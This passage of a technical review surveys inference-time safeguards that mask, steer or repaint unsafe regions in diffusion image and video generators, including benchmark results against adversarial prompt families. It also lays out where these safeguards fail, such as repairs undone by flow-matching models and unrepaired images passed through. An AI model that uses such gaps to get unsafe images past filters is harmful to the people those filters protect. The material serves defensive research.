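$$Z_{\text{new}} = (1-\bar M)\,Z + \bar M\,Z'$$

The layer keeps its original output where the risk is 0 and uses the safer version where the risk is 1. The safer branch has no fixed substitute, so the model generates something that fits the scene. In the published examples, a gun became a toy and a ghost became a snowman.

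Zhang and colleagues trained the safer branch with Direct Preference Optimization, a technique that learns from pairs of outputs in which one is better, here a safe and an unsafe image. Training pushes the model with the add-on to denoise the safe image better than a frozen copy of the original model does, and the unsafe image worse. Nobody has to mark the unsafe region in these images, because the mask is used only during generation. The detector, however, learns from images with outlined regions (about ten per concept in the accuracy tests), so the paper's statement that SafeCtrl needs no pixel-level annotation holds only for the suppression stage.

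On I2P, the masked add-on cut nudity detections from 586 to 55. Applying the same add-on to the whole image cut them slightly further, to 48, but made the images much less faithful, with an FID of 20.69 against 12.14 with the mask.

It is less clear how well the detector outlines harmful content. Zhang and colleagues had no large public set of unsafe images with outlines, so they tested it on cars, faces and horses. The overlap between predicted and true regions averaged 72%, 78% and 66%, respectively. Blood or a wound may be harder to outline than these solid objects with clear edges.

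### Example images help to find the region

Any probe has trouble representing a whole category of harm with one description. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, point out that "violence" covers blood, weapons and fistfights, which look nothing alike. Their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), splits each category into such families and gives each one a few harmful keywords ("blood splatter"), safe counterparts ("clean scene") and example images. An operator can edit these keywords and images without training anything.

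At each step, the sampler first checks whether the user's prompt and the harmful concept shift the noise prediction in similar directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. Once the cosine passes a threshold, the correction turns on and stays on for the rest of the run. This test for harm does not depend on the rescaled map.

To find the region, the sampler computes one map from a family's keywords and another from its images. For the second map, Kil and colleagues average the CLIP vectors of the images and put the result where a word would go in an otherwise empty prompt. This single vector has no layout of its own, so the shape of the map comes entirely from the queries. At each cell the sampler takes the larger of the two values, and then assigns the cell to whichever family scores highest there. The correction is

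$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}} = \hat\epsilon + s \sum_f M_f \odot \big(d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

where $M_f$ is the mask for family $f$, the symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and each $d$ is the shift in the noise prediction that a set of keywords causes. The images therefore help only with where to act. Text still determines what the region turns into, as in earlier guidance methods.

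The mask also doesn't fully exclude any part of the picture. Before comparing families, the method passes each map value $A$ through a smooth threshold, $1/(1+e^{-10(A-\beta)})$. For nudity, the text threshold $\beta$ is 0.10, so a cell with no attention still gets a weight of $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27, and the sampler applies at least 27% of the full strength everywhere. For violence, $\beta$ is 0.30 and the minimum weight is about 0.05. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that the background keeps "a small positive weight". As with Safe Latent Diffusion, the edit stays local partly because the correction is small in harmless areas.

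A vision-language model labelled each image as safe, partial, fully unsafe, or not relevant if it had lost its subject. The table shows the rounded percentage of images labelled safe or partial, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 60 of the most toxic I2P prompts per category.

| Version | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Shocking | Illegal activity | Harassment | Hate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
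| No safeguard | 68 | 37 | 43 | 15 | 32 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Full method | 98 | 88 | 58 | 93 | 47 | 63 | 67 | 74 |
| Without example images | 98 | 72 | 35 | 85 | 45 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Without keyword maps | 97 | 87 | 50 | 88 | 32 | 40 | 67 | 66 |

The strongest rival that Kil and colleagues tested in this setting averaged 57.6%. The images helped most with self-harm and violence and made no difference for sexual content, which a few words describe well. Kil and colleagues also credit the images with the large gains on harassment, but the version without images did slightly better there, by one prompt out of 60. On self-harm, the version without images scored below the unprotected model, possibly because generated images that lost their subject count as failures.

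Removing the timing test and correcting at every step made the results worse, lowering the average to 63.8%. The method's main drawback is that a 50-step image takes about 5.3 times as long to generate as it would without a safeguard, although a 10-step run still matched or beat the rival methods at 50 steps.

### Restricting the flow of unsafe information in diffusion transformers

Kil and colleagues also ran their method on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, reading the map from the part of its shared attention operation that links image patches to text. The average on I2P rose from 41.2% to 65.0%. But with shared attention, unsafe content can reach an output patch from the text, from other output patches and, in an image editor, from the patches of a reference picture that the user supplies.

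In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these routes in two versions of FLUX.1, one that generates images from text and one that edits them. At each layer and step, they averaged the attention between each pair of groups over ten prompts.

When the model generated an image from text, attention from the output to the prompt dominated for only about the first three of 28 steps. After that, the output patches attended mainly to one another, so the text had little further influence. In editing, the output kept attending to the reference picture for most of the run, and its attention shifted to its own patches only in the last few steps. An unsafe reference picture therefore influences the output for much longer than an unsafe prompt does. This also explains why a safeguard that acts only on the text can fail in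 an editor, where the instruction may be harmless and the nudity comes from the picture.

The researchers' safeguard, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), therefore looks for unsafe content in the output patches, whichever route it took. Beforehand, Yang and colleagues generate a few unsafe images, outline the unsafe parts with Grounded-SAM, and store the attention outputs of those patches from the final step as "anchors". During generation, each output patch gets a score

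$$s(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{O(i)\cdot o}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $O(i)$ is the patch's current attention output, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of anchors and $D$ is the length of the vectors. Patches that score above a threshold (0.6 for nudity) form the mask. Because the formula averages dot products, it gives the same result as one dot product with the average anchor. The whole set of anchors thus works as a single direction, which may be why more examples hardly help. With anchors from two images, 9.3% of outputs remained unsafe, and with eight images 8.9%.

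The raw mask tends to consist of scattered patches, so UVR keeps only the connected regions that hold most of the score. This step matters a good deal. Without it, the unsafe share for nudity was 19.9%. For editing, where the location is less certain, UVR keeps more regions and widens them.

UVR edits the masked region differently depending on the task. In text-to-image generation, it replaces almost all of the attention output of the unsafe patches with random noise, but only during the early steps. The model then treats these patches as unfinished and fills them in from their surroundings, with little further input from the prompt. Without the noise, 39.4% of outputs were unsafe, only slightly fewer than the unprotected model's 43.2%. Adding noise at every step cut this to 0.8%, but the outputs for weapons matched their prompts less well.

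A short burst of noise would not be enough in editing, because the reference picture would supply the same content again. There UVR works on the attention scores throughout the run. It multiplies the scores between unsafe output patches and anything outside the output image by 0.2, or by 0.4 at the edge of the region, and slightly strengthens the links to safe output patches. (Multiplying by 0.2 pulls a score towards zero, so it weakens a strong link but would strengthen one whose score was negative.)

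The number of unsafe images fell from 207 to 40 on 854 sexual prompts from I2P, and from 449 to 97 on 1,039 adversarial prompts. When the researchers gave the editor unsafe images as reference pictures, unsafe edits fell from 175 to 46 for the I2P pictures and from 402 to 151 for the adversarial ones, so editing remained the harder task. A version of Safe Latent Diffusion for the same models did almost as well on the I2P prompts, with 46 unsafe images, but left 319 unsafe edits of the adversarial pictures.

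The paper reports "erase rates" of 91% for generation and 77% for editing, both higher than the reduction in unsafe images. The 91% is the share of all images from adversarial prompts that were safe, but 57% were already safe without any safeguard. The safeguard reduced the number of unsafe images by 78%. The 77% seems to compare the 46 unsafe edits with all 207 reference pictures. Only 175 edits were unsafe without protection, so the reduction is 74%.

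Detection was good for nudity, with 98% accuracy and false alarms on 6% of harmless captions. For weapons, the false alarm rate was 18%, and 40% of images generated from weapon prompts still showed a weapon, down from 72%. UVR took 25 seconds for an unsafe image and 21 for a safe one, compared with 19 for the unprotected model.

### Video

In a video the unsafe region moves, so a fixed mask soon misses it. *EraseSAE* (2026) describes a mask that the sampler recomputes at every denoising step by multiplying a map of the foreground by a map of the concept across all frames. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026) presents SIRUS, a method that does not need a mask. It finds the prompt tokens that refer to the unwanted concept, weakens them, and then steers the whole video away from the concept. Across five concepts on the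 CogVideoX model, SIRUS suppressed the target in 70.4% of videos, compared with 44.4% for an earlier method, VideoEraser. The target still appeared in about a quarter of all sampled frames. Unlike a still image, a video can remain unsafe even when a safeguard works on most of its frames.

### What a mask needs in order to work

A mask's accuracy depends on the detector that produces it, and the detector has to work on latents that are still mostly noise. The evidence on how early it can do so is mixed. In the *SafeCtrl* tests, the overlap between predicted and true regions was low in the early steps and levelled off only in about the last fifth of the run. Yang and colleagues found a clear signal at the very first step. With anchors for the singer Taylor Swift, the highest score averaged 0.58 in images of her and 0.19 in unrelated ones. The two tests used different models and measured different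 things. The second shows that a detector can tell early on whether something is present, which is easier than tracing its edge. An early mask may therefore identify the right content but get its outline wrong. By the time a sharper outline is available, the model has already settled the layout.

The unsafe content also has to occupy a limited region, as bare skin, blood and weapons do. An artist's style covers the whole canvas, so a mask for it would spread over most of the picture and would no longer confine the edit, even if the correction worked. Harassment and illegal activity are harder still, because the harm often lies in how people in the picture relate to one another. When one person mocks another, no patch is unsafe on its own. The results of Kil and colleagues fit this pattern, with success rates of 88% or more for sexual, shocking and violent content but 47% for illegal activity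 and 63% for harassment. The comparison is rough because the model that judged the images agreed with human raters on 93% of sexual images but only 70% of harassment images.

Even a perfect outline of a region is not enough to determine whether its content is harmful. A bare chest has the same shape in a medical illustration as in pornography. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on UVR alone in fields such as medicine, art and journalism, where harmfulness depends on context.

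## Can an unsafe region be repainted during generation?

Most of the methods in the previous section adjust the noise prediction or the attention output inside a region. Inpainting replaces the region's content entirely. A safeguard can inpaint the finished picture, or it can inpaint an intermediate picture and resume generation from the result, so that the remaining denoising steps blend in the new content. A less drastic option keeps the region's latent and uses a different prompt to guide that region for the remaining steps.

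### Repainting the finished picture

Repainting after generation is the simplest approach because the safeguard works on a clean image and needs no access to the generator. *ReVision* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sends each finished image to a vision-language model, which identifies any prohibited content, draws a box around it, and writes a safe replacement such as "a clothed woman". An editor built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 then repaints the content, using an attention map as the mask. In one example without the box, the mask extended too far, and an edit meant to dress a nude woman also altered the clothed man beside her. ReVision therefore allows changes only where the mask and the box overlap.

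In scenes with several people or objects, confining the edit to the box reduced the change to the background from 0.166 to 0.058 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. Much of this reduction is built into the test, because Singh and colleagues measured the background only outside that box. Their study with 35 students is better evidence. The students recognized the prohibited content in about 96% of judgments on original images and 15% on edited ones, or 10% when vague answers such as "superhero" are excluded. But the method can repair only the images it detects as unsafe, and the detector flagged only 59% of the images generated from nudity prompts, though some of those images may have shown no nudity.

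In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blur the unsafe region instead of repainting it. When a text classifier flags the prompt, their system generates a provisional image and disturbs one patch of its latent at a time. It then blurs the patches whose disturbance makes the picture less similar to the unsafe concept. NudeNet's nudity detections on the sexual prompts in I2P fell by 96.7%, though NudeNet may miss a blurred body that a person would still recognize. Blurring cannot add unsafe content, but it leaves an obvious mark on the picture.

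### One flagged image in GuardPaint

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) repaints the picture before generation finishes. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adds three networks: an auditor that looks for unsafe content, an inpainter that repairs it, and a small policy network that chooses the settings for each repair.

In the earlier street scene, a nude figure covers a tenth of the picture. Near the end of the run, GuardPaint decodes the latent into an image. The auditor estimates the probability that the image is unsafe and classifies it as safe, nudity or violence. GuardPaint starts a repair if the probability reaches 0.40 or the class is nudity or violence. Otherwise the run continues as normal.

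On test images, the auditor's recall was 0.78 for nudity and 0.89 for violence, so it missed 22% of the nude images. Its precision was 0.90 for nudity and 0.85 for violence. Recall is probably lower in real use. Another AI model labeled the images, and Dhoot and colleagues dropped borderline ones before setting the test images aside. The images were also finished pictures from public datasets, while in use the auditor has to judge unfinished ones.

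GuardPaint then builds a mask from the auditor's coarse risk map, which has 7 × 7 cells at the auditor's standard input size. (The settings also list a larger input for late steps, which would give about 12 × 12 cells.) GuardPaint enlarges the map to 512 × 512 pixels, selects the 15% of pixels with the highest risk, and softens the mask's edges.

That 15% is the same for every picture. The nude figure covers 10% of the street scene, so at least a third of the mask falls on harmless content, perhaps on the pedestrian beside it. If the figure filled 40% of the picture, the mask would miss more than 60% of the figure. The policy network can widen the mask somewhat, but the procedure doesn't measure how large the harmful region is. Disciplined Diffusion handles this better by choosing its threshold from the distribution of values in each map, so the masked area can grow or shrink.

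### Five candidate repairs

The policy network proposes five combinations of settings, including the guidance scale, the width and softness of the mask, and the random seed. The inpainter then paints one repair for each combination. It works from the user's original prompt, which may describe the content it has to remove, so it has to be trained to paint something safe anyway.

To train the inpainter, Dhoot and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model on about 2,000 examples of safe repairs. They then rewarded it for reconstructing safe images better than a frozen reference model, and unsafe images worse. Because there are many ways to reconstruct an image badly, early versions filled the hole with plain blue or smudged the body until it was unrecognizable. A penalty on large departures from the reference model discouraged smudging, and the inpainter learned to paint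 clothing instead.

The auditor scores each repair for safety ($S$), visual quality ($P$), fidelity to the prompt ($F$) and confidence that the unsafe content is gone ($B$). With $S_0$ as the safety score of the unedited picture, a repair's utility is

$$u = \max(0,\ S - S_0 - 0.01)\cdot B \quad \text{if } P \ge \tau_P \text{ and } F \ge \tau_F, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The thresholds for the quality and fidelity gates, $\tau_P$ and $\tau_F$, change during the run and are about 0.63 and 0.52 when it is 90% complete. These values assume that the paper's time variable measures progress through the run, as its explanation of the gates implies, although elsewhere the variable measures the remaining noise. The table shows invented scores for five repairs to the street scene, where the unedited picture has a safety score of 0.20.

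| Repair | $S$ | $P$ | $F$ | $B$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Fails the quality gate |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.9 | Fails the fidelity gate |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.8 | Utility 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.7 | Utility 0.41, wins |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.5 | No safer than the original |

The two safest repairs are not selected here. The fidelity gate can work against safety, because a repair that removes what an explicit prompt asked for will match that prompt less well. Dhoot and colleagues therefore relax the gate slightly near the end of the run.

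The rule also sets no minimum safety score. A repair that raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22 can be chosen if the other four fail, even though the picture is still unsafe. Because the same auditor triggers the repair and scores the results, a mistake it makes about the original picture may recur when it judges the repairs. The researchers acknowledge that attacks on the auditor itself remain an open threat.

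### Returning the repair to the run

The winning repair is a clean picture, but the latent in the run still contains noise. GuardPaint encodes the repair with the generator's own encoder and then has to fit it into the noisy latent. How it does so depends on the way the generator mixes image and noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon \quad \text{(SD 1.5 and SDXL)}$$

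$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon \quad \text{(SD 3.5 and FLUX.1)}$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is noise. The older U-Net models use the first rule, where $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed noise schedule. Flow-matching models, which learn to follow a straight line from noise to image, use the second.

For the U-Net models, Dhoot and colleagues tried three simpler methods before settling on a fourth. Adding fresh noise to the repair left a visible join, because the noise inside the mask no longer matched the noise around it and the model treated the boundary as an edge in the scene. Blending in the repair without added noise produced flat, oversaturated patches. The third method ran the sampler backwards from the repair to find a noisy latent that would lead to it, but the user's prompt also steered this reversed run and pulled the region back towards the unsafe content.

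GuardPaint uses null-text inversion, which adjusts the numbers that represent the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance. It tunes them for ten optimization steps, until the model's guided prediction of the clean image matches the repair, and leaves the weights and the user's prompt unchanged. It then blends the repair into the latent inside the soft mask. The next denoising step should preserve the repair, because the model's prediction now matches it.

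Null-text inversion relies on the older noise schedule, and GuardPaint leaves a flow-matching version to future work. For SD 3.5 and FLUX.1, which use flow matching, it adds noise to the repair using the straight-line rule. With 30% of the noise remaining, for example, the inserted latent is 0.7 times the repair plus 0.3 times noise. Once less than a quarter of the noise remains, GuardPaint blends in the clean repair directly. This gives the repair roughly the right noise level, but the model can still follow the original prompt again. When GuardPaint repairs an image early, the model can partly override the repair and leave a blurred or incoherent patch.

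### Attack results

The table gives attack success rates for three published families of attack prompts.

| Model | Attack family | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
| SD 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| SDXL | MMA | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |

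GuardPaint stopped about three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks from the SneakyPrompt family on SD 1.5, but only 15% of those on FLUX.1-dev. Scores for how well images matched their prompts stayed within 0.05 of the unprotected models' scores.

Dhoot and colleagues copied the "before" rates from a benchmark, *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025), instead of measuring them. These rates are all multiples of 0.25%, consistent with 400 prompts, but the "after" rates are not, so the two columns probably come from different numbers of prompts. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it passes both a prompt filter and an image filter and produces a harmful image that matches the original prohibited request. This strict definition helps to explain why the rates are low even without GuardPaint. It also means that an attack can fail because the repair changed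 the image's subject, even if the image is still harmful.

### When no repair passes

If all five repairs have zero utility, GuardPaint keeps the original latent and continues generating the unsafe image. This rule protects harmless images from bad edits after a false alarm, but it also lets through images that the auditor correctly flagged. In a test with ten attack prompts on SD 3.5 Medium, the auditor triggered 18 rounds of repair, and GuardPaint accepted a repair in only 10 of them. A later audit can trigger another repair attempt, but nothing blocks the image after the last audit. An operator could add an ordinary image filter at the end to block images that GuardPaint fails to repair.

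Acceptance does not guarantee a safe result either. FLUX.1-dev had the highest acceptance rates in the same test (91% to 100%), yet GuardPaint did little against SneakyPrompt on that model. The two results used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the observation that flow-matching models can undo a repair after the auditor has approved it.

Repairs are also slow. With five candidates, each audited step that triggers a repair adds 7 to 8 seconds on SD 1.5 or SDXL and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. A harmless picture needs only one pass through the auditor. ReVision takes about 7 seconds to check any picture and another 1 to 2 seconds for each item it repaints.

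The auditor's three classes limit what GuardPaint can repair. None of them covers hateful stereotypes or discriminatory imagery, so even severe cases would not trigger a repair.

### Why GuardPaint audits so late

Dhoot and colleagues recommend auditing only the last two denoising steps because, they argue, recognizable structure appears after 70–80% of the run and earlier audits would examine mostly noise. By then the layout is fixed, so the inpainter can add clothes to a figure but cannot easily change the pose or composition that made the scene sexual. With so few steps left to blend in the repair, the method is also close to repainting the finished image, and the researchers did not test whether it works better than doing so.

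GuardPaint may start late partly because its auditor decodes the noisy latent itself. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead decodes the model's current estimate of the finished image, which can be calculated at any step by subtracting all the predicted noise at once. Bodies and birds were visible in these estimates while the ordinary intermediate images still looked like static. According to *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), even simple linear classifiers can detect strong safety signals in a generator's responses early in the run. An auditor with clearer input could therefore act sooner, although on flow-matching models GuardPaint would first need a way to make early repairs last.

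### Giving the region a different prompt

*Concept Replacer* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of reinsertion because it never removes the region from the generation run. It fine-tunes a copy of the U-Net to locate a concept from as few as one to ten labelled examples. This copy runs at two or three steps, roughly a quarter to a third of the way through generation. If it finds the concept, the cross-attention layers use its mask to blend two outputs, as in SafeCtrl, but the output used inside the mask comes from a separate replacement prompt.

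The latent inside the mask stays in place, and the generator gradually changes it to match the replacement prompt. On I2P, this reduced nudity detections more than Safe Latent Diffusion or ESD did. On harmless captions, FID rose only from 14.50 to 15.15. But the locator's precision on nudity is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy on photographs of faces and cars. Its overlap with the true regions averaged 78% for faces and 69% for cars.

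An advantage of repainting during generation is that the model that makes the image also paints the replacement. GuardPaint and ReVision instead use Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the new content, whichever model made the picture, so a FLUX.1 image gets a patch from a much older and weaker model. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces fidelity somewhat, and Singh and colleagues report occasional mismatches in style.

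Concept Corrector also switches prompts within a region, but only if it detects the concept early. It checks the estimated final image twice during generation. If the first check finds the concept, it applies a replacement prompt inside a mask. If the second check finds it, the replacement applies to the whole picture, because content that appears only late, such as a painter's style, often has no single region and leaves little time for a gentle correction. Meng and colleagues report that, with this method, most of the concepts they tested appeared in fewer than 5% of images. The operator must choose one replacement per concept in advance and use it for every scene, whereas ReVision's detector writes a new one for each picture.

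## At which denoising steps should an intervention act?

GuardPaint audits only the last two denoising steps, while Safe Latent Diffusion at its Maximum setting corrects the image from the first step. The timing can vary this much because a generator sets different features of an image at different steps. A correction made after a feature is set barely changes it, and one made much earlier may also change the rest of the image.

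### Critical windows

A critical window is a short stretch of the generation process in which one feature of the output becomes fixed, such as whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) defines it by adding noise to a finished image for a time $t$ and then having the model denoise it again. If the original image shows a cat, the result is still a cat when $t is small, but can be anything the model generates when $t$ is large. The window is the range of $t$ over which the result changes from the first outcome to the second.

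Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, work out the simplest case. The data form two round clusters with a spread of 1, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The noising process shrinks every point towards zero and adds fresh noise, so the spread stays at 1 while the centres move to $\pm e^{-t}\mu$. The noise hides the difference between the clusters once the centres are about as far from zero as the clusters are wide:

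$$e^{-t}\lVert\mu\rVert \approx 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \approx \ln\lVert\mu\rVert$$

For $\lVert\mu\rVert = 20$ this happens at about $t = 3.0$, and for $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$ at about $t = 0.7$. Generation runs in reverse, from large $t$ down to 0, so the model determines the large difference first.

The table shows how often an observer who sees only the noisy state can correctly guess which cluster the finished sample will belong to. This frequency is $\Phi(e^{-t}\lVert\mu\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

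| Noise time $t$ | Large difference ($\lVert\mu\rVert = 20$) | Small difference ($\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 51% |
| 4 | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 84% | 54% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 77% |
| 0 | 100% | 98% |

At $t = 2$ the model has all but settled the large difference, while the small one is still close to a coin flip.

Li and Chen extend this to clusters within clusters, such as brown cats within cats within animals. They prove that sampling determines the cluster in separate stages, from the coarsest level to the finest. The gap between two stages grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the distances at those levels. If groups lie 20 apart and members of a group lie 2 apart, the gap is about $\ln(20/2) = 2.3$ units of noise time.

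A safeguard would ideally act in such a gap. If the clothed and nude versions of a figure differ much less than a street with the figure differs from a street without it, then for some steps the figure is already fixed but its clothing is not. A correction during those steps can clothe the figure without removing it. If the nudity depends on the pose or the whole composition, the clothed and nude versions differ a lot, the choice between them is fixed early, and there may be no gap.

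### What the theorems assume

The 2024 proof covers data made of several clusters, each strongly log-concave (roughly, with a single well-behaved peak). It assumes an error-free denoiser and continuous time, and its error bound grows with the number of dimensions. *Blink of an eye* removes the condition on the clusters' shape and the dependence on dimension. It requires only that each noisier version of a sample depend on the previous version alone. This also holds for language models, where "noising" means deleting the last token, and for text diffusion. In text diffusion, the window narrows as the two candidate texts differ in more tokens.

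Both theorems describe noise levels high enough to blur the differences within a group but low enough to keep the group distinct from everything else. Some features have no such noise level, so neither theorem guarantees that a window exists.

Where a window exists, the guarantee can be loose. In the two-cluster case with an error tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee places the change between $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert - 1.4$ and $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert + 3.0$. That is 1.6 to 6.0 for the large difference and anything up to 3.7 for the small one. The two ranges overlap from 1.6 to 3.7, although most of the actual change happens at different times for the two differences. The window is "narrow" in the sense that its width does not grow with the separation or the number of dimensions.

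The guarantee also weakens for rare content. The bound on the error in *Blink of an eye* is

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $W$ is the ratio of outputs without the feature to outputs with it. If half the outputs have the feature, the bound is $1.7\varepsilon$. If nude figures make up 1% of what a model draws for some prompt, $W$ is 99 and the bound is $71\varepsilon$. The quantity it limits can never exceed 1, so the theorem then says nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.014.

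Finally, the proofs treat generation as an exact reversal of the noising process, but classifier-free guidance departs from that. The theory gives good reason to expect large differences to settle before small ones, but it doesn't predict the step number at which this happens in a particular model.

### Changing the prompt during a run

The most direct measurements of timing come from Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues' *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (December 2025). They start a run with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and let the run finish. A vision-language model then judges whether the person looks old. They repeat this with 100 random seeds at every step to measure how often the new concept still appears. They discard seeds that produce the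 concept from the neutral prompt alone, since those would count as successes wherever the switch came.

In tests of about 800 combinations of concept and scene on five generators, style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be introduced early. Age and gender could usually be introduced as late as the middle of the run, and accessories such as glasses even later. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a new accessory appeared in 70% of runs when it was introduced 42% of the way through, and in half of them when it was introduced 54% of the way through. This order fits the theory, since changing the season alters nearly every part of a picture and adding glasses alters very little.

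The best steps for intervening also depend on the model. The flow-matching models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 generally fix an image's content earlier and more abruptly than the older diffusion models. For accessories, the halfway mark for success came at 59% of the run on SDXL and 47% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For physical traits on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it came at 31%. A schedule tuned on an older model may therefore start too late on a newer one.

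The timing also depends on the scene. Concepts that suit the scene can generally be added late, but unusual ones must be present early to appear at all. On SDXL, a baby could be added later in a playground scene than in a bus stop scene, and the reverse was true for a teenager. Hospital scrubs could be added later in a hospital than on a street, and a suit later on a street than in a hospital. A cat could be added to a living room later than a horse could.

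This suggests that nudity could emerge at later denoising steps in a beach picture than in a picture of a business meeting, so a safeguard would need to stay active for longer on the beach picture. This is an extrapolation, because Sammani and colleagues did not test nudity or violence, and the closest category they tested was clothing.

A safeguard also has to keep a concept out or remove it, which is harder than inserting one. Sammani and colleagues tested removal on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL by starting with the concept in the prompt and dropping it partway through the run. Removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did, though the removal results were less stable and they did not use them as a main measure. They suggest that the first steps under the concept's prompt have already steered the image towards it. The insertion figures therefore probably set too late a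 deadline for a safeguard. But dropping a word is a weak intervention, and guidance that pushes the image away from the concept may work until somewhat later.

### Reversing guidance partway through

Li and colleagues built a whole-model edit around this question of timing. Their method in *Set You Straight* is called ANT, and it rests on an observation about ordinary guidance. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the noise prediction with the prompt and the prediction without it. Normal guidance adds a multiple of $\delta$ at every step. They added it for the first $k$ steps and subtracted it from then on:

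$$\tilde\epsilon = \begin{cases}\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\delta & \text{for the first } k \text{ steps}\\[2pt] \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - s\,\delta & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

If the prediction for one cell is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.95 before the switch and −0.55 after it.

Counted from pure noise, their settings of 45, 35 and 25 correspond to reversal after 5, 15 and 25 of 50 steps:

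- After 5 steps, the picture lost its structure.
- After 15 steps, the picture kept its structure but specific attributes changed. A doctor became a model, a man became a woman, and both old and young people became middle-aged.
- After 25 steps, only fine details changed.

According to the paper, the early steps bring the sample to a plausible kind of image, here a person, and the later steps determine which image of that kind it becomes. Reversed guidance then steers the sample away from the doctor but still produces a picture of a person. The evidence for these three settings is a panel of example pictures rather than a count.

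Reversal alone would be a poor safeguard, because it pushes away from everything in the user's prompt. ANT therefore trains the reversal into the model's weights for prompts that name the unwanted concept. For these prompts, the training target is the original model's ordinary guided prediction at early steps, then points away from the concept at later steps. Two further loss terms keep the model's predictions without a prompt unchanged.

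In training, the switch comes after 7 denoising steps for nudity, 10 for celebrities and 3 for artistic styles, which is earlier than the example pictures would suggest. The setting for styles is even earlier than the reversal that destroyed the structure of those pictures, so the best step for reversing guidance during generation doesn't carry over directly to training. The order of the settings still agrees with the prompt-switching experiments, in which style had to enter the prompt before most human attributes.

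ANT reduced nudity detections on I2P from 743 to 23, while ESD-u reduced them to 123. Timing accounts for only part of ANT's reduction, because training the entire U-Net left 295 detections. The count fell to 23 only when training was restricted to weights that were repeatedly important for nudity across many prompts and seeds.

### Why training on late steps changes early ones

One shortcut is to train the model to avoid the concept only at the later denoising steps. Li and colleagues tried this while erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used an automatic detector to check whether the model still drew the erased celebrities and whether it could still draw 100 others it was meant to keep.

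| Training | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Avoid the concept at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Avoid it at later steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Also hold early predictions for the concept in place | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Also hold predictions without a prompt in place | 4.3% | 88.1% |

Leaving out the early steps recovered only 3 of the 16 percentage points that the other celebrities had lost. The likely reason is the one mentioned earlier, that all steps share the same weights $\theta$. If training on late steps changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the prediction at an early step shifts by approximately

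$$\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{\partial \theta}\,\Delta\theta$$

This is zero only if the early prediction does not depend on the weights in the direction they moved, and training on late steps does nothing to make it zero. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but the next row of the table supports it, because adding an explicit penalty on early changes recovered more than leaving out the early steps.

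Guidance and steering avoid this problem. If their gate is closed for the first 15 steps, those steps run exactly as they would without a safeguard.

### Fixed schedules

The simplest approach is to start the intervention at a step the developer chooses in advance, as Safe Latent Diffusion does after its warm-up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a later example in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*. They learn a single safe direction in the space of encoded prompts and add it to each user's encoded prompt. To learn it, they take prompts such as "an image of nudity" and adjust the direction until the predicted noise matches a prediction that guidance has pushed away from nudity. The direction has only 845 adjustable numbers, takes about 15 minutes to learn and adds no computation during generation.

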